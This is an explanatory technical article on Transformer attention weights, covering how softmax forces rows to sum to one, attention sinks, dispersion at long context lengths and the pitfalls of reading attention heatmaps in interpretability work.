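# Do attention weights reflect learned dependencies or artifacts of softmax?

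## How attention weights are computed and what they are taken to show

Attention moves information between words in a Transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models. For each word, the network computes a row of attention weights, which set how much information that word takes from each of the others. A function called softmax produces these weights, making each one positive and each row sum to one, even where the text has nothing worth connecting. Researchers often draw the rows as a heatmap, a grid in which darker cells stand for larger weights, and interpret a dark cell as a connection between two words that the model has learned from language. But some of what appears in the grid comes from softmax's requirement that each row sum to one.

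### From tokens to weights

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a channel that every layer reads from and writes to.

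Attention happens in heads, several of which work in parallel within a layer. The original Transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) presented in *Attention Is All You Need*, had token vectors of 512 numbers and eight heads per attention layer, each working with vectors of 64. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at token $i$. A head has three learned matrices of its own, and from them it computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token:

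$$q_i = x_i W^Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W^K, \qquad v_j = x_j W^V.$$

The head matches the query of one token against the keys of the others, and the value vectors hold the content that it passes on once the matching is done. The result of a match is the attention score (also called a logit), a dot product divided by the square root of the vectors' length $d_k$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

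Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is meant to help training. If the entries of $q$ and $k$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so scores tend to be larger in magnitude when $d_k$ is large. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that these large scores push softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish.

Softmax then turns the scores in a row into attention weights:

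$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})} \qquad \text{for } j \le i.$$

The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A model that predicts the next word needs the mask because it could otherwise copy that word from the input. Programmers implement the mask by setting the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, whose exponential is zero. Models that read a whole sentence at once, such as the encoder half of a translation system, omit the mask and sum over all tokens.

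Last, the head adds up the value vectors in proportion to the weights, and an output matrix $W^O$ brings the sum back to the size of the residual stream:

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_i = \text{head}_i W^O.$$

With several heads, the layer adds all their outputs to the stream.

An attention heatmap shows only the weights, which determine where a head moves information from. $W^V$ and $W^O$ determine what information it moves, and Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are entirely separable. Also, after the first layer, the vector at the position of "dogs" already contains information from other tokens, so a large weight in the column marked "dogs" is a weight on whatever that position now holds, which may or may not be the noun.

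### One row by hand

A toy attention head with $d_k = 4$ and two-dimensional value vectors processes the four tokens "Both old dogs bark". This example uses invented numbers and follows the row of attention weights for "bark", whose query is (2, 0, 2, 0).

| Token | Key | Dot product | Score | Exponential | Weight | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | (2, 0) |
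| old | (1, 0, 0, 3) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 | (0, 1) |
| dogs | (2, 1, 1, 0) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.76 | (1, 2) |
| bark | (0, 2, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 | (1, 0) |

The exponentials add up to about 26.5, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The output is

$$0.04\,(2,0) + 0.10\,(0,1) + 0.76\,(1,2) + 0.10\,(1,0) = (0.94,\ 1.62).$$

On a heatmap this row has one dark cell, at "dogs", and most readers would say that the verb has found its subject.

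If nothing in the sentence matches the query and all four scores are 0, each weight is 0.25 and the output is the plain average of the value vectors, (1, 0.75). The result is the same if all four scores are −10. The head therefore adds a sizeable vector to the residual stream even when nothing matches the query.

The head can add almost nothing, which researchers call a no-op, by giving a high score to a token whose value vector is near zero. If "Both" has a score of 5 and the value vector (0, 0), and the other scores stay at 0, the weight on "Both" rises to 0.98 and the output shrinks to (0.01, 0.02). The row again has one dark cell, but it belongs to a token that supplies no content.

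### Where the word-link reading came from

The practice of reading attention weights as links between words is older than the Transformer. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) added attention to a recurrent network (one that reads its input word by word) that translated English into French. Before producing each French word, the network scored every position in the English sentence, turned the scores into weights with softmax, and took a weighted sum over the positions. Bahdanau and colleagues interpreted each weight as the probability that the French word translates that English word, and plotted the weights in greyscale. In one plot, "zone" aligns with "Area" in "European Economic Area", skipping the two words before it, as French word order requires. They said the plots show which source positions were considered "more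 important" for generating each word.

This was a fair reading for translation, since anyone who knows both languages can check an alignment, and three of the four plotted sentences were drawn at random from the test set. But the check shows only that the links are plausible, not how far the network relied on them. Bahdanau and colleagues also saw an advantage in not needing the artificial empty word to which older translation systems assigned words without a counterpart. That claim looks a little weaker in hindsight, because the low-content token in the toy row above does much the same job as the empty word, and trained Transformers have something very like it.

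Vaswani and colleagues applied the practice to attention within a single sentence. Their appendix pictures attention in the fifth of the encoder's six layers. Many heads there connect the verb "making" with the distant words that complete the phrase "making … more difficult". Two heads have very sharp weights for the word "its", so they suggested that these heads work out what a pronoun refers to. They wrote that the heads "clearly learned to perform different tasks" and, more cautiously, that many appear to behave in ways related to syntax and meaning. The pictures are examples, and they gave no count of how often a given head does the same thing in other sentences.

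People still first learn about attention through examples in which the weights are read as dependencies between words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, introduces attention with "The chicken didn't cross the road because it" and a schematic in which "it" attends strongly to "chicken" and "road", its two possible referents. A recent monograph, *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), lists heads that attend from verbs to their subjects and from pronouns to their antecedents among the standard learned patterns. This reading has persisted during a long dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output.

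### Forced, learned in response, or learned from the text

"Learned or artifact?" sounds like a choice between two answers, but a feature of an attention pattern can have three origins.

Some features of attention weights follow from the formula, whatever the scores are. Under a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is always 1. This is true in both trained models and models with random parameters, so the weight carries no information about language.

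Other features are learned responses to the constraint. The main example is the attention sink: a token, often the first, that receives much attention from many tokens whatever its meaning. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), who coined the term in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, came across it when they had the model Llama-2-13B read a long book while keeping only the 1,024 most recent tokens in memory. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better, came out at 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens of the text along with the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. Then they put line breaks in place of those four opening tokens, and it was 5.60. What the tokens said hardly mattered, so long as something stood there to take up the weight. (Xiao and colleagues write "attention scores" for the numbers after softmax, as many papers do; in the terms defined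 above these are weights.)

Attention sinks are common. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that the first token frequently gets the largest weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used language models. They also define a sink more strictly, as a token that receives a high weight but contributes little.

Attention sinks are both learned and an artifact of softmax. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that sinks emerge during pre-training, and only after effective optimization on enough data, so training produces them. It also found that no sinks emerged in models of up to a billion parameters when sigmoid attention replaced softmax. Sigmoid attention computes each token's weight separately, so the weights in a row need not sum to one.

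Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that softmax makes attention sinks necessary for one small task. The model must output the average of the preceding tokens' vectors when it reaches a marked trigger token, and zero everywhere else. Any one-layer softmax model whose error is close enough to zero must, with high probability, put nearly all its weight on the first token at every non-trigger position. A model with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves the row unnormalized, can solve the task perfectly with no weight on the first token wherever the output should be zero. The task is artificial and real heads do more varied work, but Ran-Milo points to a head in Google's Gemma 7B with the same two modes, which becomes active at apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token.

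A weight reflects a learned dependency when it is high because the head learned during training to track a relation between tokens. The clearest small example is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer attention-only models. An induction head searches the context for an earlier occurrence of the current token. If there is one, the head attends to the token that came right after it and makes that token a likelier prediction. Elhage and colleagues tested this on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow others doesn't help, and the heads still found the repeats.

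If the current token has not occurred before, the same head attends to the first token and does nothing. One row of a head's attention matrix can therefore show a learned dependency while the next shows a learned response to softmax. It makes little sense to classify whole heads as meaningful or as artifacts, because the answer can differ between rows and sometimes between single cells.

### High weight, detected relation, used relation

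Even when a cell looks like a learned dependency, people tend to conflate three claims about it. One is that the weight is high, which anyone can check by looking at that cell.

The claim that the head detects a relation has to be tested on many sentences. The weight must follow the subject when the subject moves, and do so more reliably than a positional baseline, which guesses from distance alone (for example, "always the previous word"). The toy row can't show this because the subject in "Both old dogs bark" is also the word before the verb. The dark cell would look the same whether the head attends to subjects or always attends to the previous word.

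The claim that the model uses the relation is causal. To support it, researchers have to change the weights or remove the head (an ablation) and find that the output changes as expected if the model uses the relation.

An attention heatmap can highlight the right noun even when the model gives the wrong answer. *Attention by Synchronization in Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2026) includes results for small softmax models trained on subject-verb agreement and tested on sentences with a distractor, a second noun that the verb should ignore. Over five training runs, the verb's average weight was 0.59 on its subject and 0.24 on the distractor when the model predicted correctly. When it predicted wrongly, both weights were lower, at 0.23 and 0.06, but the subject's was still well above the distractor's.

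In the four runs that trained successfully, 77% of the errors in which the subject received clearly more attention than the distractor were close calls in the model's output, so the attention may still have helped, but not enough to produce the correct prediction. In the fifth run, which reached only 78% accuracy, the attention weights favoured the distractor when the model was wrong.

A model can also depend on attending to tokens without depending on their content. When Xiao and colleagues dropped a book's opening tokens from memory, the model's predictions collapsed, so it depended on attending to them. But four line breaks in their place worked almost as well, which shows that the model depended on having somewhere to put its attention weight.

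## What softmax imposes before anything is learned

The features of an attention heatmap that follow from the softmax formula alone take only a few lines of algebra to derive. Consider one row of a head's attention matrix, in which a token can attend to $n$ tokens with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$. The weights are

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(s_j/T)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} \exp(s_k/T)},$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a number that divides the scores before softmax. Ordinary attention has $T = 1$.

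### Relative weights that add up to one

The weights in each row sum to 1, so a head cannot leave a row blank when nothing matches its query. The toy row for "bark" showed this when all its scores were equal. The average weight in a row of $n$ tokens is $1/n$, which is 0.5 for two tokens and 0.01 for a hundred. The top rows of a causal heatmap are the shortest, so they tend to look darker than the bottom rows regardless of the words.

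The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so softmax gives every visible token a weight above zero, although a computer may round a very small one down to zero. White cells on a heatmap are therefore small weights, and these can add up to most of the row. If one token has a weight of 0.13 and 999 others share the rest equally, each has about 0.0009 and its cell looks blank, but together they make up 87% of the row. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that softmax can never fully disconnect two tokens that the mask allows to interact, which has consequences once a model stacks several layers.

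Adding the same constant $c$ to every score in a row changes nothing, because it multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, $e^{c/T}$. *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (2026) gives this proof and adds that the constant may depend on the content of the row. Only differences between scores matter:

$$\frac{\alpha_j}{\alpha_k} = \exp\left(\frac{s_j - s_k}{T}\right).$$

A weight therefore measures how well a token matches the query relative to the other tokens in its row, not in absolute terms. This makes it risky to compare cells down a column of a heatmap. A token with a score of 3 gets a weight of 0.25 if the other three tokens in its row also score 3, while a token with a score of 1 gets 0.87 if the other three score −2. The second cell is much darker, even though the match is weaker.

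### Order comes from the scores, contrast from the temperature

The exponential function is increasing, so a higher score always means a higher weight within a row. Softmax also determines how far apart the weights are, and the temperature adjusts this spacing. The toy row for "bark" had scores of 0, 1, 3 and 1, which give the following weights at three temperatures.

| Temperature | Both | old | dogs | bark | Entropy |
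|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.962 | 0.018 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 1.31 |

The last column is the entropy $H = -\sum_j \alpha_j \log \alpha_j$, the usual measure of how spread out a row is. It is 0 when one token has all the weight and $\log n$ when all tokens have equal weight (1.39 for four tokens). Researchers often call a low-entropy row "sharp".

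Entropy can only rise with temperature, or stay level if all the scores are equal. To see this, write $\beta = 1/T$ and $Z = \sum_k e^{\beta s_k}$. The first derivative of $\log Z$ with respect to $\beta$ is the mean score under the attention weights, $\mathbb{E}[s]$, and the second derivative is the variance of the scores under the same weights. Since $H = \log Z - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[s]$,

$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(s), \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \frac{dH}{dT} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{T^3}.$$

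*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) gives the derivative with respect to $\beta$, and the chain rule gives the version in $T$. Variance is never negative, so the entropy never falls as $T$ rises. In the toy row, the variance at $T = 1$ is 0.89, so near $T = 1$ the entropy rises at a rate of about 0.89 per unit of temperature.

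A trained model usually has no separate temperature setting, but the scale of its matrices has the same effect. Doubling every entry of $W^Q$ doubles the scores, which is the same as halving $T$. The darkness of the top cell in an attention map therefore depends on how large the matrices are as well as on how well the token matches. The identity of the top token is better evidence of what the head has learned, though that token may be an attention sink.

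At low temperatures, a token can get nearly all the weight even if its score is only slightly higher than the others. If the only two tokens have scores of 3.00 and 3.05, their weights are nearly equal at $T = 1$ (0.49 and 0.51). At $T = 0.01$ the second has 0.99, and a heatmap would show a confident choice based on a difference of 0.05. In *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism*, Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) prove a bound on how quickly the weights can change with the scores. The bound grows as $1/T$ until it reaches a fixed ceiling. They raise this as a problem for training, since small updates can then change the weights sharply, but it is equally a problem for anyone reading a single heatmap.

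Contrast also affects what a model outputs. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) raised the attention temperature in every layer of a model that had memorised questions and answers about fictitious authors. They used GPT-4o to separate the factual words in each answer from function words such as "is" and "the". The model became less certain about both kinds, but its error grew far more steeply on the factual words. In the first layer, raising the temperature changes the contrast within each row but not the order. In later layers the order can change too, because their inputs have changed. Two models can therefore behave differently even if their heatmaps rank the tokens identically.

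### How far ahead a token must be

Suppose a head has to give one of $N$ tokens a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$. Let $R$ be the range of the row, meaning its highest score minus its lowest, and set $T = 1$. Each of the $N-1$ rivals is at most $R$ below the leader, so the leader's weight cannot exceed

$$\frac{1}{1 + (N-1)e^{-R}}.$$

Requiring this to be at least $1-\varepsilon$ and solving for $R$ gives

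$$R \ge \log\frac{(N-1)(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this bound in *Learning Less Is More*, a study of how attention scores grow during training. The bound is exact when the rivals have equal scores. The table below gives the weight of a token that leads equal rivals by 5, and the lead it would need for a weight of 0.9.

| Tokens in the row | Weight with a lead of 5 | Lead needed for a weight of 0.9 |
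|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.91 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 9.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 13.7 |

In all three rows, the token's weight is $e^5$, or about 148, times that of any other token. Only the number of other tokens changes. On a heatmap with a fixed colour scale from 0 to 1, the token's cell is nearly black among 16 tokens and invisible among 100,000. If the plotting software rescales the colours to the largest weight in the row, the cell is black in every case, and the reader cannot tell that in the 100,000-token row the head puts 99.85% of its weight on other tokens.

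The fading is unavoidable if the scores stay within fixed limits. Suppose they all lie between $m$ and $M$, and write $\delta = M - m$. The numerator of $\alpha_j$ is then at most $e^{M/T}$ and the denominator at least $n e^{m/T}$. Swapping the two limits gives the matching lower bound, so

$$\frac{1}{n}e^{-\delta/T} \le \alpha_j \le \frac{1}{n}e^{\delta/T}.$$

Every token's weight shrinks toward zero in proportion to $1/n$, which Veličković and colleagues call dispersion. The largest weight in the table stays 148 times each of the others at any length, so the weights keep their order and do not become equal.

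This applies to a Transformer only if its scores stay within limits. Veličković and colleagues prove that they do if the model has a finite vocabulary and continuous layers. With finitely many possible input vectors, each feedforward layer can produce only outputs of limited size. An attention layer's weights sum to one, so it only averages its value vectors and cannot exceed their limits. The normalization therefore helps to guarantee that scores in later layers stay within limits, which makes the weights there disperse.

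The proof does not cover some models that subtract a penalty from each score in proportion to the distance between the tokens, because such scores have no lower limit. The exponentials of distant tokens' scores shrink so fast that their sum stays bounded however long the text is, so recent tokens keep their weight. *Why Do Accumulated Transformations Extrapolate?* (2026) derives a similar dispersion result from an assumed limit on the scores, but describes it as "not a theorem about all trained transformer logits".

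The concentration of attention also depends less on the number of tokens than on how many score close to the highest. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (2026) uses the number of tokens within a given gap of the top score to predict when attention becomes uniform and when it concentrates on one token. Ten thousand tokens that score 20 below the top token take almost no weight from it, but if ten others tie with it, they together receive most of the weight.

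Dispersion also occurs without the exponential. Mudarisov and colleagues replace the exponential with any smooth positive function of the score that does not depend on the length of the text, and still get weights of order $1/n$ for scores within fixed limits. Dividing by a sum over the row causes the dispersion, so a different positive function in the numerator would not prevent it.

The limits in real models are wide enough for some heads to avoid dispersion at practical lengths. Veličković and colleagues fed about 4,000 tokens of program code to Google's Gemma models and measured the spread $\delta$ in every head. In the 2B model it ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 and averaged 5.69. At $T = 1$, a token can hold half of the weight against at most $e^\delta$ other tokens, which is around 300 for the average spread and 2.6 million for the largest. A row with only small weights in a long document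 may therefore result from length in one head but not in another, and the scores are needed to tell which.

Large spreads also require large matrices. For a query computed from vector $y$ and keys computed from vectors $x_k$, Veličković and colleagues prove that

$$\delta \le 2\,\sigma_{\max}(W^Q)\,\sigma_{\max}(W^K)\,\lVert y\rVert\,\max_k \lVert x_k\rVert,$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is a matrix's largest singular value, the most it can stretch any vector. The proof bounds each dot product by the product of the two vectors' lengths. Transformers normally rescale the vectors to a standard length before attention, which leaves the two matrices as the main way to make attention sharper. A network with small random matrices cannot produce a sharp row in a long text, so sharpness there does show that training has done something. It does not show that the head has found the right token.

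### Tests on inputs longer than those in training

Veličković and colleagues tested dispersion on a task chosen to suit softmax. Each input was a set of items, and each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and one of ten classes. The network had to predict the class of the item with the highest priority. Only its single attention head could combine the items. During training, each set contained 5 to 16 items.

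| Items in the set | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.6% | 94.3% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 22.6% | 12.4% |

These accuracies are averages over ten training runs, and guessing would give 10%. Heatmaps show that the head focuses clearly on the top item at the sizes used in training, but spreads its attention more evenly as the number of items grows beyond those sizes. The researchers then lowered the softmax temperature for high-entropy attention rows, without retraining the model. This raised accuracy only slightly, from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% at 16,384.

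Setting the temperature to zero removes dispersion, because all the weight goes to the highest score, but it doesn't correct errors in the scores themselves. In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) trained similar softmax networks on the same task and set their temperature to zero. At 4,096 items they were right on only 36.3% of sets. The learned scores had small errors that depended on an item's class, equal to 1.9 to 6.0 thousandths of the priority range. Among 16 items the top two priorities are rarely that close, so training put no pressure on the networks to remove the errors. Among thousands of items the errors often determine which item scores highest. Mohsenvand calls this a failure of resolution. The class errors alone predicted each network's accuracy at 4,096 items to within half a percentage point.

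The networks that Mohsenvand trained did worse than the published ones, by up to 18.5 points, so the 36.3% does not measure the original model. It still makes the original decline from 98.6% to 12.4% harder to interpret. Some of that decline probably comes from scores that rank the wrong item first, which is a flaw in what the network learned that no change of temperature would fix.

Mohsenvand also isolates dispersion, using the card game SET. Three cards form a set if each attribute, such as colour or shape, is the same on all three or different on all three. The attention layer is given one card and must judge whether any two cards on the table complete a set with it. Mohsenvand set the layer's parameters by hand so that the correct pair always had the highest score. With a temperature tuned for 8 cards, the layer began to make mistakes at 48 cards, and with one tuned for 32, it began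 to make them at 256. When Mohsenvand lowered the temperature in line with the logarithm of the number of competing pairs, the layer made no mistakes up to 364 cards, the largest table tested. Layers trained on 8 cards showed the same pattern, scoring 72.0% at 364 cards, and 99.8% with the same parameters at zero temperature.

A row can thus be pale because softmax diluted a correct ranking of the pairs, as in the SET layers, or because the ranking was wrong, as it often was in the softmax networks on the priority task. The weights alone cannot distinguish these cases unless we know which token should rank first, and even then the score gap is more informative. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) therefore measures the gap between a head's two highest scores, to separate the head's ability to select a token from the effect of normalization.

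Some models already correct for length by multiplying the scores by $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. This turns a lead of $g$ in score into a factor of $n^g$ in weight, so a token that leads every other by more than 1 keeps its weight as the text grows. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows in a simplified model that this is the critical rate. With less scaling, the tokens' vectors collapse onto a single direction, and with more, each token attends only to itself. This result helps explain why Qwen, a family of language models, and YaRN, a method for extending a model's context, use logarithmic scaling. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) identifies dispersion as the cause of failures in models that search very large collections of documents, and tests a similar correction.

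### The heatmap that equal scores produce

The causal mask produces its own pattern in a heatmap, which is easiest to see when all scores are equal. Each token then divides its attention evenly among itself and the tokens before it, so every unmasked cell in row $i$ has a weight of $1/i$. For eight tokens, the columns look like this.

| Token attended to | Average over all 8 rows | Average over rows that can see it | Weight in the last row |
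|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.215 | 0.245 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.152 | 0.203 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.111 | 0.177 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.079 | 0.159 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 0.054 | 0.145 | 0.125 |
| 7 | 0.033 | 0.134 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.016 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The first column averages 0.34 and the last 0.016, a ratio of more than 20 to 1, although the head scores all tokens equally. Part of the gap arises because later tokens are masked in most rows, and the masked cells count as zeros in the average. Leaving those zeros out reduces the ratio to 2.7. The rest comes from the short rows at the top, where the weight is split among few tokens. Multiplying each weight by the number of tokens visible in its row removes both effects, since with equal scores every visible cell then equals 1.

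This pattern is a useful null model because it is the heatmap to expect from a head that has learned nothing. Untrained Transformers come close to it. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Transformers Are Born Biased* that small random matrices give scores centred on zero with very little variation, so the weights are nearly uniform. Chowdhury (2026) shows in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* that rotary position encoding, a common way of representing token positions, makes no difference at this stage. It rotates queries and keys, and rotating a random vector doesn't change its distribution if all directions are equally likely.

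The null model, in which all scores are equal, explains a bright first column in a short example but not an attention sink in a long one. With 1,000 tokens, the first column averages only 0.0075 under this model. To receive a large share of the weight in late rows, the first token must have higher scores than the other tokens. This is consistent with the finding that sinks emerge only after enough effective training.

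Stacking layers strengthens the bias towards early tokens. The second layer attends to vectors that already contain earlier tokens, so it receives the first token both directly and through every later token. With eight tokens and equal scores, two layers give the last token a mixture of the original tokens in the proportions shown in the first numerical column above, with 0.34 from the first token and 0.016 from the last. Wu and colleagues prove that, as layers are added, the first token's share approaches 1 whatever the words are, provided the matrices stay within fixed limits. The proof depends on softmax never giving a visible token a weight of zero, so every path back to the first token carries some weight.

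Their proof leaves out the residual stream, which carries each token's own vector past the attention layers. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) notes that the full collapse onto the first token does not happen in modern large models. Chowdhury includes the residual stream and gets a U-shaped curve, in which the first tokens and the last one have the most influence on the final output. Chowdhury checked this prediction on an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model by measuring how much a small change at each of 2,048 positions affected the final token's vector. The rank correlation between theory and measurement was 0.99.

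The evidence does not establish Chowdhury's claim that this geometry is the true origin of attention sinks. The curve describes influence that accumulates over many layers, whereas a sink is a large weight in a single head, and all the weights in the last row of the null heatmap are equal. Li and colleagues suggest a more direct link. The first token can only attend to itself, so its attention output is one value vector, while later tokens get averages in which random differences largely cancel. The first token therefore stands out before any training, and Li and colleagues report that this difference is causally linked to the sinks in trained models. The difference could make the first token an easy target for a sink during training, but training still has to produce the high scores.

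Comparing the same network before and after training helps separate the effects of the architecture from what the model has learned. Chowdhury joined 300-token extracts from different documents without separators and again measured each position's influence on the final token. The untrained network gave a smooth U-shaped curve, unaffected by the document boundaries. After pretraining, the curve was still U-shaped but had a deeper trough and sharp spikes at those boundaries.

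## What can be learned by looking at attention heatmaps

Heatmaps have helped researchers find several mechanisms that later tests confirmed. A head that attends to the previous token produces a bright line just below the main diagonal. An induction head produces a parallel line further down wherever a passage repeats. A head that attends mainly to separators, such as full stops, produces bright columns.

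Such patterns are easy to measure. The induction score, for example, is a head's average weight on the token that an induction head should attend to, and a program can compute it for every head in a model. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) also identifies previous-token and induction heads, but does so by using sparse autoencoders to inspect all 144 heads of the language model GPT-2 Small. Sparse autoencoders break a layer's output into features, which are directions in the model's activations that each tend to go with one recognisable kind of text. Because these features describe what a head writes to the residual stream, they provide a check on labels based only on where the head attends. The bright separator columns are also real, though many are attention sinks and have little to do with grammar.

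### How a heatmap can mislead

The choice of example sentence can determine what a head appears to do. GPT-2 Small has two induction heads in the same layer, 5.1 and 5.5, and both attend to the expected token when a long phrase repeats. Kissane and colleagues tested them on random tokens. When only one token matched the earlier text, head 5.5 had an induction score of 0.7 and head 5.1 scored below 0.3. With longer matches, head 5.1's score rose above 0.7.

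They then took real passages with a longer match and replaced one token, so that only a single token still matched. Head 5.1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. Someone who had plotted only the original passages would probably have given both heads the same label.

Averaging over heads can produce a pattern that no head has. If one head puts nearly all its weight on the subject and another on the previous word, their average shows attention split between the two. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) measured what averaging can hide in a Transformer that answers questions about images. The model had four layers of 12 heads. They calculated the rank correlation between each attention map and a record of where people had looked to answer the same question.

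| Attention map | Correlation when the model was right | Correlation when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All heads in the last layer, averaged | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| All heads in the best layer, averaged | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Best single head in a single layer | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Ray and colleagues used separate data to choose the "best" maps, those that best distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Only the single head showed a statistically significant difference, and it was small. The average over the best layer looked more human-like but was less informative about whether the model would be right.

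Colour scales cause trouble when each map has its own. The usual last step in drawing a heatmap over an image, as Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, describe it, is to rescale the map by its own minimum and maximum:

$$L' = \frac{L - \min(L)}{\max(L) - \min(L)}.$$

Suppose a model divides an image into 196 patches. One head's weights on the patches range from 0.0050 to 0.0052, and another's range from 0.0001 to 0.4. If each heatmap is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the nearly uniform head appears to focus on part of the image. Printing the original range beside each map would show the difference.

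A bright column can also hide everything else in the row. Take the toy row for "bark" from earlier, and raise the score of "Both" from 0 to 8 so that it acts as a sink. Its weight becomes 0.992 and the weight on "dogs" falls to 0.007, so "dogs" looks blank on a scale from 0 to 1. Softmax preserves the ratios between the other tokens, so leaving out the sink and rescaling recovers the row they would have had without it:

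$$\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_{\text{sink}}} = \frac{\exp(s_j)}{\sum_{k \ne \text{sink}} \exp(s_k)}.$$

This gives "dogs" a weight of 0.79. But the correction can mislead in the opposite direction, because the resulting dark cell represents less than 1% of the head's attention. The bright column is also ambiguous, because the causal mask alone brightens the first column in a short example, and heads that move very different amounts of information can produce identical columns.

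Labels given to attention heads based on one narrow task often fail on other text. Researchers gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences that introduce two people, such as John and Mary, and then have Mary give something away, so that the correct next word is "John". They found that head 10.7 made the correct name less likely and called it a negative head. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) examined the same head on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that earlier occurrence and makes the word less likely. After "All's fair in love and", it makes "love" less likely and therefore the correct word, "war", more likely.

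McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head did except this mechanism, which alone reproduced 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions. The head was mostly a useful correction for indiscriminate copying, although it had looked harmful on the name task.

This case also shows that a dark cell can mean a head is suppressing the word it attends to rather than copying it. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) identifies the head that most strongly suppresses a repeated name in each of three models. From the position where the model makes its prediction, these heads gave that name average attention weights of 0.934, 0.336 and 0.527. A heatmap shows the same connection whether the head promotes the name or suppresses it.

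Most attention heads seem to have several functions, at least in GPT-2 Small. Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features most closely tied to each head and found only 14 heads whose features were all closely related. They estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. This estimate depends on human judgement about which features belong together, but they confirmed one case without using features. Head 10.2 both copies digits from earlier in a text and completes web addresses, and removing it harmed performance on each task more than removing any other head in its layer.

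### HeadVis and the full range of a head's behaviour

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an interactive tool that Anthropic released in May 2026 for studying attention heads across a broad range of text, and uses it on the company's model Claude Haiku 3.5. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier tool that plots the queries and keys from many inputs in a shared space. HeadVis adds ways to examine why a head attends to a token and what the head then writes.

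HeadVis opens with a scatter plot of all the heads, which users can arrange by measures such as layer or induction score. Choosing a head brings up passages from a large dataset, grouped by their highest attention weight. Each token's colour shows the largest weight in its row, and hovering over the token shows where that weight goes. HeadVis also lists the tokens most involved in the head's attention. Anthropic's internal version lets users type their own sentences. Lin and Chanin (2026) report in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that the tool now covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

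Another view plots the head's query, key and output vectors, using principal component analysis to show the directions in which they vary most. Separate clusters suggest that the head has more than one behaviour. HeadVis selects the token pairs for this plot by the size of the head's output, which should exclude attention sinks with near-zero value vectors.

The tool can also split an attention score into contributions from pairs of features. If features $f_a$ add up to the vector at the attending token $i$, and features $g_b$ to the vector at the attended token $j$, then

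$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_{a,b}(f_a W^Q)\cdot(g_b W^K).$$

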